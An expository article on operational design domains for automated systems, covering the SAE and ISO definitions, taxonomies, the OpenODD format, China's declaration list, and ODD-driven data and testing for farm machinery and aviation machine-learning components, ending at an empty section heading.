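# Operational design domains for AI systems in civilian and military use

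## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD, or just "the domain") is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The idea comes from automated road vehicles, and engineers now also use it for ships, trains, farm machines and ordinary software.

The developer of an invented grocery delivery robot has cleared it for dry pavements in daylight. This is a small domain with three attributes, which are conditions that can each be measured or named: the robot must be on a pavement, the pavement must be dry, and there must be daylight. At noon on a wet pavement, the robot is outside its domain, even though two of the three conditions are met.

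Most definitions go back to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE, an engineers' association that writes standards for the vehicle and aerospace industries, defines the domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Each feature has only one domain, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are within their limits.

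That last rule shrinks a domain quickly. In a made-up example, a town's pavements are dry for 70% of the hours in a year, and half of all hours are daylight. If the two are independent, the robot is allowed to work for 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the year. If the pavement must also be free of roadworks, which holds 90% of the time, the share drops to 31.5%.

A standards catalogue still lists SAE International's April 2021 edition as the latest. The matching ISO/SAE document, published in 2021 under the same title, is under review. DIN, the German standards institute, says work on revising that document began in August 2023.

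### How the term spread

The first version of J3016, from January 2014, used the term "driving mode" instead of "operational design domain". SAE International now advises against "driving mode" as imprecise because it omits many relevant conditions. "Operational design domain" had its own entry by the June 2018 edition, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), part of the British standards body's vocabulary, uses the definition from that edition.

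The definition needs additions for off-road machines. Unlike a car, a harvester threshes while it drives, and the threshing usually determines its speed and path. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the work process to the description, along with such things as soil condition and the crop's growth stage. The paper also reviews older off-road documents. One is mining-industry guidance on collision avoidance, which covers dust, lighting, terrain and whether a machine is reversing. Another is a NATO standard for modelling vehicle mobility, which gives a probability that a vehicle will get across a piece of ground. According to the paper, the NATO standard addresses the domain only "implicitly", so part of the concept's spread consists of researchers recognising an existing practice under a newer name.

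*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an "operational envelope" for ships, which Rødseth and colleagues derived from the road definition. According to the paper, the envelope also includes the human crew's abilities and the fallbacks, meaning what the system or its operator does after a failure. For rail, *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) cites a 2021 conference paper on an operational design domain for remotely driven trains.

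The widest version comes from Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, who apply the idea to any computing system S:

ODD_S = {(u, c) : c ∈ C, u ∈ U, and (u, c) satisfies (R, B, C)}

Here c is a context the system may work in, u is the utility it delivers there, R is the list of requirements, B the constraints and C the contexts the designers had in mind. The domain becomes a set of pairs, so the same performance can be inside it in one context and outside it in another. The paper's example is a wireless sensor network that can deliver 30 packets of data a second under light interference (0 to −10 dB) but only 10 at −30 dB. A demand for 25 packets a second is inside the domain under light interference but outside it at −30 dB. The robot's domain could likewise allow walking pace on smooth paving and half that on gravel.

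Weyns and Andersson also hold that every piece of software has a domain, whether or not anyone defined it. ISO (2022) uses the word in a different sense in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, noting that "designed" in the definition means "specified", which makes the domain something a person has declared. The declared limits can be narrower or wider than the system's real ones. SAE International acknowledges that revenue and risk management also shape the choice of domain, so a maker may declare less than the machine can do. The declared sense is more useful for safety work because a limit has to be stated before anyone can test against it.

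### The domain and the world around it

Three related terms describe the conditions a system encounters, rather than the conditions its developers designed it for. They come from ISO 34503, the standard for specifying an operational design domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) presents a draft of that standard.

| Term | Meaning | The delivery robot |
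|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions the developers designed the system for | Dry pavements in daylight |
| Operational domain | All conditions the system could meet where it is in use, designed for or not | Rain, dusk, ice, crowds, roadworks |
| Target operational domain | Conditions expected in one planned deployment | One town centre, October to March |
| Current operational domain | Conditions at this moment | 15:40, light drizzle, pavement half wet |

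The draft's definitions of the operational and target domains differ by little more than a phrase about deployment. The published version, in FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in a European vocabulary of automated mobility, defines the target domain as the conditions in which people will expect the system to operate, some of which may lie outside its design domain. A town that buys the robot for winter deliveries has chosen a target domain with a lot of rain and darkness, but the purchase does not change the robot's design domain.

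ISO describes the operational domain as generally a superset of the design domain. This is often true, but the design domain can also include conditions that are absent from the deployment. For example, the developer might have approved the robot for cobbles and then sold it to a town that has none. The conditions that matter for safety are the real ones that the design domain leaves out, and ISO acknowledges in its draft that in practice no definition will cover every condition a system meets in deployment.

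A domain exit is the moment when current conditions stop satisfying the domain description, though a brief lapse need not count as an exit if the system can handle it. SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines and meets a short stretch where they are obscured. The feature can continue for a while by using a map or following the car ahead. For the robot, a metre of pavement under a dripping awning would be a similar case, provided that its developer had planned for dripping water.

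### Why Level 4 is not Level 5

J3016 is best known for its six levels of driving automation. Level 0 has no automation, and at Levels 1 and 2 the system helps a human driver. At Level 3 the system does all the driving inside its domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Systems at Levels 4 and 5 need no such person, because they can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop) by themselves. In the summary table in ISO 21448, these two levels match in who steers, who watches the road and who handles the fallback, and differ only in the domain, which is "limited" for Level 4 and "unlimited" for Level 5.

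A car that drives itself faultlessly around one city centre and nowhere else is therefore Level 4, and SAE International considers it wrong to call such a car fully automated. Strictly, the robot has no SAE level because J3016 covers motor vehicles on roadways, but by analogy it would be Level 4 if it could handle its own fallback. The driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades are also Level 4, so a level is a poor guide to difficulty unless the domain is also given. SAE considers a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather much more technically demanding than those shuttles.

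A Level 5 vehicle's domain is called "unlimited", but the vehicle only has to handle roads in its region that a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, so a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road may still stop it. A car can also remain Level 5 if it is confined to the United States because Canadian or Mexican law bars it. Because a level describes what the manufacturer designed the car to do, a Level 5 car that fails on one road would not lose its level for that reason alone. I read "Level 5" as a claim about design intent that no finite set of tests could establish.

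### What a domain promises

The developer offers evidence from tests that the system performs acceptably inside the domain, but none for conditions outside it. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with 13 people from car makers, suppliers and research and public bodies, describes this as a guarantee of a specific level of safety that holds only in a clearly specified and tested domain. "Guarantee" seems too strong to me, because tests only sample the conditions in a domain. Limiting the claim to the tested domain is sound, though. The robot may work perfectly well on a wet pavement, but nobody has grounds for relying on it there. Most interviewees also wanted a description of a margin beyond the domain where performance is degraded but still safe.

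A safety claim that covers only a defined domain gives little assurance if nothing keeps the system within that domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore counts enforcement of the domain as part of safety. If the robot's domain excludes night, for example, a person or component has to stop it from setting out after dark.

The boundary matters more when the system contains a model trained on data. An engineer who writes a braking rule by hand can usually say which speeds and slopes it assumes, but a neural network trained on photographs to recognise kerbs contains no such list. The network will also return an answer for a scene unlike anything in its training set, and Weyns and Andersson point out that it may not be feasible to guarantee how precise such answers are. Heyn and colleagues argue that without a clear domain, developers cannot find the right data for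 training and validation.

The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as where the kerb is. Training examples follow a distribution P_train(x, y), and cases in use follow P_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that these distributions differ. A single input unlike those in training is called an out-of-distribution input.

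Distribution shift can raise a system's error rate even when the system stays inside its domain. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the robot misjudges 1% of kerbs on bare pavement and 20% of kerbs under fallen leaves. If leaves covered 2% of the kerbs in the tests, the measured error was 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. In November leaves cover half of the kerbs, and the error becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. The pavement is still dry and the sun is up, so the robot still meets every condition of its domain. A robot can also leave its domain without any shift, because the street just past the edge of a permitted zone may look exactly like the streets inside it.

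### Three ways a mismatch does harm

When the real conditions and the domain do not fit together, the harm can come about in three ways.

1. **The condition was never specified.** The leaves are one example. Slope is another, since "dry pavements in daylight" would admit a very steep street. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, use Canton Avenue, a partly cobbled street less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh on which cars slide in winter, to show why a circle around a city centre is not enough. Their checklist runs on through glare, radio interference, out-of-date maps and local habits of giving way.
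2. **The condition was specified, but the system did not detect it.** The domain excludes wet pavement, and the robot's camera takes a wet patch for a shadow. The robot carries on as though it were still inside.
3. **The system detected the condition, but no safe response existed.** Rain begins while the robot is halfway across a tram line. It registers the rain correctly and stops, which is the worst thing it could do there.

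ISO 21448 sorts related problems by cause. Its two categories are insufficiencies of specification, such as requirements that omit an uncommon road sign, and performance insufficiencies, such as a sensor with too short a range. The three mismatches sort problems by where the protection breaks down, and the third can have either cause. For example, nobody may have specified what to do on a tram line, or the motors may be too weak to clear it in time.

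The distinction matters because one remedy can't replace the other. A better rain sensor won't help with leaves if the robot isn't set up to check for them, and adding leaves to the written domain won't help on the tram line.

The conditions described so far do not include an opponent trying to make the system fail. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to another standard, and the one addition a reader proposed to Koopman and Fratrik's list was an assessment of malicious exploitation. Military use does not necessarily involve an opponent either. One of SAE International's example domains confines a vehicle to a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. A contested environment is a setting in which an opponent actively tries to deny, degrade or deceive the system. A countermeasure is an action the opponent takes to make the system fail, such as jamming its radio link, setting out a decoy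 or using camouflage. A concept of employment is a military description of how, where and for what a force will use a system. It is therefore closer to the target operational domain than to the design domain, and the difference matters for rules such as DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

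## How a domain is written down for road vehicles

A developer writes down a domain in four steps. The first is to choose a taxonomy, an ordered list of the conditions worth describing. The second is to set a range for each attribute in the list. The third is to add rules that link one attribute to another, and the fourth is to put the result into a form that software can read.

### The taxonomy

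BSI published a taxonomy for automated driving, PAS 1883, in August 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in August 2023. ASAM, a non-profit association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes, writes standards for vehicle development and testing. According to an ASAM concept paper, ISO 34503 uses the PAS 1883 taxonomy in a format for writing domain definitions.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the published text of ISO 34503, sorts conditions into three groups.

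| Group | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed location | Road types, lanes, junctions, signs, road surface, school zones |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, air, light and data links | Rainfall, wind, airborne particles, illumination, connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users, the vehicle itself |

Each group contains finer attributes. Scenery includes the "drivable area", which has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, an edge and a surface. The edge can be a painted line, a shoulder or a snowbank, so a snowbank counts as scenery even though falling snow counts as weather. A bridge that opens for boats is also scenery, because it stays in one place even though its state changes. Scenery also includes "interference zones", such as streets between tall buildings or under dense foliage.

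Developers may add attributes that the standard lacks, as long as they justify where each one goes and avoid conflicts with the existing ones. ISO treats all attributes as equally important, so developers have to work out which need fine detail for a particular vehicle.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects to calling such a list of attributes an "ODD taxonomy". A design domain belongs to one system and changes whenever engineers change that system's sensors, whereas the list describes surroundings any vehicle might meet. The objection is fair, because a bus and a lorry can share the attribute "rainfall", but only the limits their makers set on it belong to their design domains.

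### Ranges and omissions

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute, so a developer who writes "light rain" must give it a number. The standard's example is less than 2.5 mm an hour. The number matters because including a broad attribute also includes every more specific attribute under it. A definition that just says "rain" covers downpours, and one that includes a port zone covers everything inside the port unless the developer explicitly excludes it.

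A limit can also have a duration. ISO's example is a domain that includes up to two minutes of heavy rain, which would suit a vehicle that can handle a short shower.

The right amount of detail depends on who is writing the definition. Under the standard, a city council can write one as part of a tender for an automated bus service, and a manufacturer can write one to support its safety case. The University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready* explains that a shared language is needed so that the council can compare the two definitions and learn whether the manufacturer's vehicle may drive on its roads.

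The developer must also decide how to treat attributes that the definition leaves out. ASAM's approach offers two modes, as Felske and colleagues explain in their work on farm machinery. In permissive mode, anything the definition doesn't mention is inside the domain, so the developer lists exclusions. In restrictive mode, anything unmentioned is outside, so the developer lists what is allowed. The developer can choose a mode for the whole definition or for a single attribute.

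Suppose a definition covers road type and rain but omits wind. In permissive mode, a gale is inside the vehicle's domain even though nobody may have tested the vehicle in one, so the omission produces a safety claim without evidence. In restrictive mode, a gale is outside the domain, so the same omission keeps the vehicle parked when it might have driven safely, which is a much better error for a safety case.

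Restrictive mode takes a lot of work, however, and Felske and colleagues warn that it can become impractical. They compromise by making the definition restrictive as a whole but each attribute permissive once the developer mentions it. A definition that mentions tractors includes all tractors, but the developer can narrow this to green tractors, and then to green tractors under 200 kW. This is close to ISO's rule about broad attributes and has the same weakness, because one loosely worded entry can include a great deal.

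Restrictive mode works for things that can be absent, such as fog or roadworks, but not for attributes that every road has, such as air temperature. A definition that excluded every temperature because none was mentioned would exclude every real road. The developer therefore has to supply a temperature range or assume a normal one.

### The domain as a set

Shakeri puts these ideas into mathematics. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the attributes, and let D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ be the sets of values they can take. The operational domain is the set of all combinations:

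OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

This is broader than the operational domain of one deployment because it contains every combination of values, including some that will never occur in a given town. The design domain is always a subset of it.

A statement compares one attribute with one value, as in "road type = motorway". A specification joins statements with "and" and can negate any part with "not". In slightly simplified notation, the design domain is then:

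ODD = {d ∈ OD : d satisfies the specification}

Shakeri's example is a system that may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. The road can be a motorway, regional or rural, and a pedestrian can be present or absent, which makes six combinations. The specification allows only one, a motorway without a pedestrian. Speed can take infinitely many values, so adding it makes the operational domain infinite, but the specification still has only three statements.

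The example also shows how translating a sentence into a formula can change its meaning. "Up to 60 km/h" includes a vehicle travelling at exactly 60, but Shakeri's formula, A₃ < 60 km/h, does not. The difference is trivial on the road, but two teams working from the two versions would disagree about whether a test run at that speed was within the domain.

Shakeri assumes the permissive mode and leaves conditional and time-dependent statements to future work. But simple conditionals already fit the grammar, because "if P then Q" means the same as "not (P and not Q)". A rule such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain" does not fit, because each statement is true or false at a single moment and contains no record of how long the rain has lasted.

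Checking whether a vehicle is inside its domain means testing whether every statement in the specification holds for the current values. Getting those values from sensors is a separate problem.

### A shuttle with five attributes

In this example, with invented figures, a shuttle carries visitors around a hospital site. Its developer sets limits on five attributes: speed *v*, rainfall *r*, steepness *k* (uphill or downhill), visibility *s* and road surface *w*. The developer also sets one linked condition, that the shuttle may go no faster than 15 km/h on a wet road.

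ODD = {(v, r, k, s, w) : v ≤ 25, r < 2.5, k ≤ 8, s ≥ 150, w ∈ {dry, wet}, and not (w = wet and v > 15)}

The linked condition is based on braking distance. On level ground, ignoring reaction time, this distance in metres is v² / (2 × μ × 9.81), where v is the speed in metres per second and μ is the friction between tyre and road. With μ = 0.7 on a dry road, the shuttle needs 3.5 m to stop from 25 km/h. If water halves the friction, the shuttle needs 7.0 m. To stop within 3.5 m on the wet road, it can go no faster than 25 / √2, or about 17.7 km/h, which the developer rounds down to 15 km/h.

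In one situation, the shuttle is driving through drizzle at 14 km/h. In another, the rain has stopped but the road is still wet, and the shuttle is travelling at 22 km/h.

| Condition | Limit | Drizzle | After the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 25 km/h | 14 km/h: passes | 22 km/h: passes |
| Rainfall | Under 2.5 mm/h | 1 mm/h: passes | 0 mm/h: passes |
| Steepness | At most 8% | 3%: passes | 3%: passes |
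| Visibility | At least 150 m | 400 m: passes | 400 m: passes |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Wet: passes | Wet: passes |
| Linked condition | If wet, at most 15 km/h | 14 km/h: passes | 22 km/h: fails |
| **Inside the domain?** | | **Yes** | **No** |

The second situation is outside the domain, even though it is within every individual limit and the weather has improved. Checking one attribute at a time would have wrongly cleared it.

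The developer also has to link the right attributes. ISO's example of a linked condition is a system that may drive at 70 km/h without rain and at 40 km/h in rain. If the shuttle's developer had likewise tied the lower speed to rainfall, the second situation would have passed because no rain was falling, even though water on the road lengthens the braking distance.

Speed is an unusual attribute because the shuttle controls it. The shuttle can return to its domain by braking to 15 km/h, but braking would not help if it were outside the domain because of a 12% slope. ISO expects the system or a human dispatcher to lower the maximum speed when it rains.

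Without linked conditions, the developer could describe the same domain in two blocks, one for dry roads up to 25 km/h and one for wet roads up to 15 km/h. The two blocks would still make up one domain, since a feature has only one domain. Each further yes-or-no link can double the number of blocks, so three links could require eight.

### A form that software can read

In a made-up notation, the shuttle's specification might look like this:

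```
speed_kmh:      at most 25
rainfall_mm_h:  below 2.5
steepness_pct:  at most 8
visibility_m:   at least 150
surface:        dry, wet
if surface = wet:
    speed_kmh:  at most 15
```

A program can compare this with thousands of recorded drives or planned tests and sort them by whether they fall inside the domain. ASAM's concept paper lists other uses, such as helping a test engineer check whether a definition contradicts itself, or helping a road operator warn a vehicle before it takes a route that exceeds its domain. None of this shows that the limits are right, because a program can still read the file if the developer types 250 instead of 25.

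OpenODD is ASAM's language for describing operational design domains. ASAM says it held the kick-off meeting for the standard in August 2022 and invited comments on the release candidate until 17 February 2025. Version 1.0.0 came out on 3 April 2025 and is free to download (ASAM, 2025). Papers that cite OpenODD with the date 2021, as Felske and colleagues do, refer to the earlier concept, not the finished standard.

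The core of version 1.0.0 is a data model, which defines how taxonomies and related ideas fit together without tying them to one file format. Developers can write a domain in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet or in the language ASAM already maintains for test scenarios, and convert it between formats. The model also covers the operational domain, the target domain and the current domain, so developers can describe a town's winter conditions and a shuttle's limits in the same terms.

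According to ASAM's *Current enrollments*, OpenODD and the other standards in its family are in maintenance mode in 2026, with small changes made continuously. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter, an engineering program manager at Volkswagen, described at an ASAM seminar in 2026 how the group's autonomous-mobility affiliate is implementing OpenODD. Volkswagen is testing its automated ID Buzz vans in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin. The talk is modest evidence of adoption, since it covers one company, which also helped to write the standard.

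### China's list of declarations

China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025 covers a wider range of conditions. Its "operational design condition" includes the people in the vehicle and the vehicle itself as well as the surroundings. The T means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. Its scope, as reproduced by 天天值得买 (2026) in *GB/T 45312-2025 智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统设计运行条件*, is general requirements and a basic set of elements for automated driving systems in passenger and goods vehicles. China issued the standard on 28 February 2025, and it took effect the same day. Huawei, BYD and NIO were among the companies that helped draft it.

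A fuller account comes from 车圈寻访社 (2026), in *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？*, a self-published article on the Chinese portal Sina. It describes these three parts:

- **Surroundings.** The list goes down to potholes, ruts, loose stones and manhole covers. It grades weather by number, with one grade of visibility running from 200 to 500 m.
- **People.** Where a person may have to take over, the system must monitor that person's attention, posture and seat belt.
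- **Vehicle.** The system must check its own speed, acceleration, sensors and detailed map.

The maker must declare each item on the list allowed or not allowed. If an item is allowed, the system must keep recognising it and drive normally. If not, the system must refuse to start or exit safely. The hospital shuttle's maker might allow wet roads but not icy ones, and the shuttle would then have to tell ice from water.

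This form removes the choice between permissive and restrictive modes, at least for listed items, because the maker must answer every line. Yes-or-no answers are also imprecise for numerical limits. The maker of a system that needs 300 m of visibility would presumably have to answer "no" for the whole grade from 200 to 500 m, unless the standard allows qualified answers.

The standard's published scope supports the article's description of the standard's subject but doesn't confirm the declaration rule, so the evidence for that rule is a secondary source. The article also interprets Chinese liability law as making the declarations a maker's promise to take responsibility within the stated limits, but the standard's published scope doesn't cover liability.

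The idea of including people and vehicle is older than the Chinese standard. ISO keeps the driver's role out of the domain definition, but ISO 34503 has an annex on "operational design conditions" that covers aspects of the vehicle's interior. Under SAE International's definitions, a vehicle whose camera fails on a dry, empty road has suffered a failure but is still within its domain, because the surroundings haven't changed. If the declared conditions include sensor health, the same fault takes the vehicle outside them. The wider list puts everything that should stop the vehicle in one place, but it makes it harder to tell from the record whether the road or the vehicle was the problem.

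### Farm machinery as a test of the taxonomy

A taxonomy written for roads may not work elsewhere, and farms are a good test because a tractor is still a vehicle that has to avoid people and obstacles. Felske and colleagues name three differences from road traffic. Farm machines come in very different shapes, and a towed sprayer can be more than 48 m wide. The machines seldom exceed 20 km/h, so they can stop within a short distance. They also change the ground they work on.

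The first two differences need only new limits or a few new attributes. The third is harder to fit in, because in ISO's scheme a bridge may open and close, but the vehicle's own work doesn't alter the scenery. A cultivator, however, turns a stubble field into a cultivated one as it drives. Felske and colleagues therefore split the scenery group into fixed surroundings and the work process. They describe each change by a starting value, a trigger and an end value. For example, when a cutter bar passes, crop height goes from 70 cm to 20 cm.

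In the set-based account, the machine's work moves it from one point in the attribute space to another, and the developer must make sure both points are inside the domain. If a cultivator's domain included only stubble, the machine would leave its domain whenever it turned around on ground it had just worked.

Felske and colleagues try out the scheme on an imagined autonomous cultivator. Their first description allows it to work day and night on any soil in Europe, as long as there is no rain, snow or hail. They then check the description against invented scenarios. They limit the slope to 10% after considering a field in the foothills of the Alps, and they exclude snow-covered and frozen ground after considering a field under snow. After considering fields in Denmark and Poland, they decide that collecting data on all of Europe's conditions would be too complex, so they narrow the domain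 to Germany.

One change shows the limits of the method. In another scenario, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden by crop residue. The imagined software might classify this person as a tree, so the revised description excludes people of 2 m or more. But tall people can still walk into the field, and the machine can't stop for a person it misclassifies as a tree. The exclusion makes the description consistent with the software, but it doesn't make anyone safer unless a fence or a supervisor keeps people out.

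On this evidence, the road taxonomy transfers fairly well. The categories for weather, terrain and moving objects stay where they are but need new entries, and the only major addition is the work process. However, the evidence consists of constructed examples, none of which shows that a real machine works safely within a domain written this way.

### No list is complete

The main objection to defining a domain this way is that no list can cover every condition in the world. Besides the steep street in Pittsburgh, Koopman and Fratrik give many examples in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*. Some places have blue stop signs, or stop signs with an extra plate that lets drivers turn right without stopping. Traffic lights can be horizontal. A lane can change direction at a certain hour, and a hurricane evacuation can bring temporary traffic rules.

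They also want the description to include how common each situation is. A toll booth or a police stop may be rare but still within the domain. The set-based account only records whether a situation is in the set, so a developer who needs frequencies has to record them separately.

According to ASAM, BSI commented in PAS 1883 that its list of attributes can never be exhaustive. ISO addresses this by letting developers extend the list and requiring a clear boundary, with a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it. This works for conditions on the list, but a vehicle can satisfy every statement in the specification while operating in a condition that the specification omits. The vehicle then registers no exit, and the fallback never starts.

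ASAM replies that completeness only makes sense relative to a reference. A list of attributes can't be complete, but a definition can be complete against a given list if it places every attribute on that list inside or outside the domain. The permissive and restrictive modes help it do so. This standard is useful because someone can check it, but the list itself can still have gaps. If it has no entry for fallen leaves, a definition can pass the check without covering them. Restrictive mode doesn't help, because software can only exclude a condition that has been named.

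Comparing several lists can reveal some of the gaps. *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance by Hawkins from a safety programme at the University of York, compares several published taxonomies. The one from the US road safety agency NHTSA draws on more than 50 sources. Another, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, has a separate top-level group for animals, and Koopman and Fratrik's list stands out for its attention to infrastructure and communications. Hawkins finds the large overlap between the lists reassuring but adds that none is guaranteed to be complete. The overlap also calls for some caution, because lists compiled from the same literature are likely to share its omissions.

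Each attribute a developer adds to the description multiplies the number of possible combinations. An illustrative domain with 20 attributes of three values each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, and one more such attribute raises this to about 10.5 billion. Hawkins warns that very detailed descriptions can become intractable and suggests starting with a coarse description that covers the whole environment, then refining each element to see whether more detail makes a difference to the vehicle. Cloud cover might need only two values for a vehicle that navigates by radar, but many more for one whose cameras work poorly in low sun.

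This means the developer has to find only the conditions that affect this particular vehicle, instead of trying to list everything in the world, which is hopeless. The search is still open-ended, and Hawkins recommends using experience from operation to decide where the description needs more detail. But a vehicle must encounter a missing condition before anyone can add it this way, which is a good reason to run early trials with a safety operator on board.

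## From the written domain to training data and tests

The hospital shuttle's domain sets limits in kilometres per hour and millimetres of rain. A neural network that finds the kerb in the shuttle's camera pictures receives only the brightness and colour of pixels, not these measurements. The developer therefore has to turn limits on the shuttle into limits on pictures, collect training pictures that cover the range within those limits, and test the network on other pictures from the same range. Aviation engineers have published detailed accounts of this work because regulators expect evidence for each step.

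### One domain for the aircraft, another for the model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) defines domains at two levels in its machine learning guidance, Issue 2 of a concept paper. It calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" for a refined version that applies only to the component containing the trained model. Car makers use the second term for the whole system, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The plainer names "system domain" and "component domain" avoid this confusion.

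Under the guidance, a company seeking approval must trace each parameter of the component domain back to a parameter of the system domain, where one exists. Some parameters, such as blur from a vibrating camera, matter to the model but do not appear in a description of the weather or the route. The component's range for a parameter can be narrower than the system's, for example if the model performs well enough only in milder weather. In exceptional cases it can be wider, because the extra range may improve the model's performance.

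Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, add a third level. Their component contains one or more models, plus the software that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs, and each model has its own domain. They sort parameters into three groups:

- **Environmental:** conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, dust or the contrast of a scene.
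- **Operational:** quantities that belong to the aircraft, such as altitude, speed and pitch.
- **System health:** whether the system must keep working with, say, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

The third group puts faults inside the domain description, as China's list for cars does and SAE International's definition does not.

One example is a component that helps with take-off. Its domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft above it. The developers have too little data from airports below sea level to train a model for them, so the model's domain starts at 0 ft. At an airport 500 ft below sea level, the aircraft is inside the component's domain but outside the model's. The component must then withhold the input from the model and pass the task to another function.

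Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the upper speed limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the developers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will find out in service that the real limit is nearer Mach 0.5.

### What a data point can be

Kaakai and colleagues also classify individual data points by their relation to the domain. The examples below apply to the take-off model.

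| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that will not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
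| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level |
| Inlier | An error that looks like valid data | An altitude of 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the listed limits, but outside if the list were complete | A reading in unusually warm air, when temperature is not a parameter |

A point's category depends on which domain it is assessed against. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose lower altitude limit is −1,300 ft.

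Novelties are the hardest to deal with because they satisfy every listed condition, like the fallen leaves on the delivery robot's pavement. Kaakai and colleagues concede that monitoring in flight may not detect them, since developers would have listed the missing feature if they could measure it. They rely instead on a thorough search for parameters during development and on analysis of data collected in service.

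Developers have little official help in applying the scheme. According to Werner and colleagues, EASA specifies objectives without tools or methods, so they propose a tabular format and try it on a collision-avoidance system. The industry standard that should fill in the process, ED-324/ARP6983, has been delayed. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Committee slides at the time gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but EUROCAE's work list has since moved it to December 2026. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a third issue of its guidance, which extends it to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

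### A drone detector

Two teams have applied drafts of this process to real image data. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects drones intruding on a sensitive site. A radar scans out to 5 km, and a camera confirms the radar's detections. The paper covers only the camera side, which must detect objects up to 800 m away.

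Experts first wrote scenarios the system must handle. In one, it is 2 pm on a clear winter day in Europe, and the system is in a built-up area with buildings under 15 m high. A drone 50 cm wide approaches from the left at 1 m/s, starting 450 m away, with the sun in view.

The team then extracted attributes and their limits from the scenarios. The intruder has two or four rotors and measures between 0.5 and 1 m. The site is urban, suburban or rural, the time is between 6 am and 10 pm, and the light ranges from sunny to slightly cloudy. A winter evening can fall within those hours and still be too dark for the light limit.

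The team also had to classify awkward cases. A drone painted green to hide against grass is an edge case, so it belongs in training and testing. Distant aeroplanes, which resemble small drones, count as outliers, and the operator can make them rare by not installing the system near an airport. The operator can enforce this exclusion, unlike the farm cultivator's rule against tall people.

The team then restated the limits as image properties, including an object's size in pixels, the image's mean brightness and how finely textured the background is. Object positions must also be spread evenly across the image, because the team chose not to rely on the radar to point the camera straight at the intruder.

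**Dataset.** The original pictures failed that last requirement because 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on them might detect drones mainly in the middle and miss one just entering the camera's view, which is when a warning is most useful. The team wrote a program that surrounds each picture with background images and crops a 640 × 640 pixel window at random, so the drone can appear anywhere in the window at its original size. They also joined pictures into mosaics with varied brightness and geometry. The final dataset is more than three times as large as the original.

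Finally, the team checked coverage by comparing the distribution of each property with its limit. Object positions were now evenly distributed. The written domain requires 95% of objects to be under 100 px², the area of a 10 by 10 pixel patch. In the check, however, the team counted boxes under 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 px², and found that almost 95% qualified. Belcaid and colleagues probably mean side length in both places, but a tester who applied the written limit literally could reject much of the dataset.

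The required accuracy is at least 90% in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest. The paper reports detailed processing times but no measured accuracy, so it shows that a team can match a dataset to a domain but not how much the matching improved detection. Cropping also produces more pictures of the same drones, so tripling the dataset this way would not add a two-rotor drone seen from below if the original set had none.

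### A runway detector

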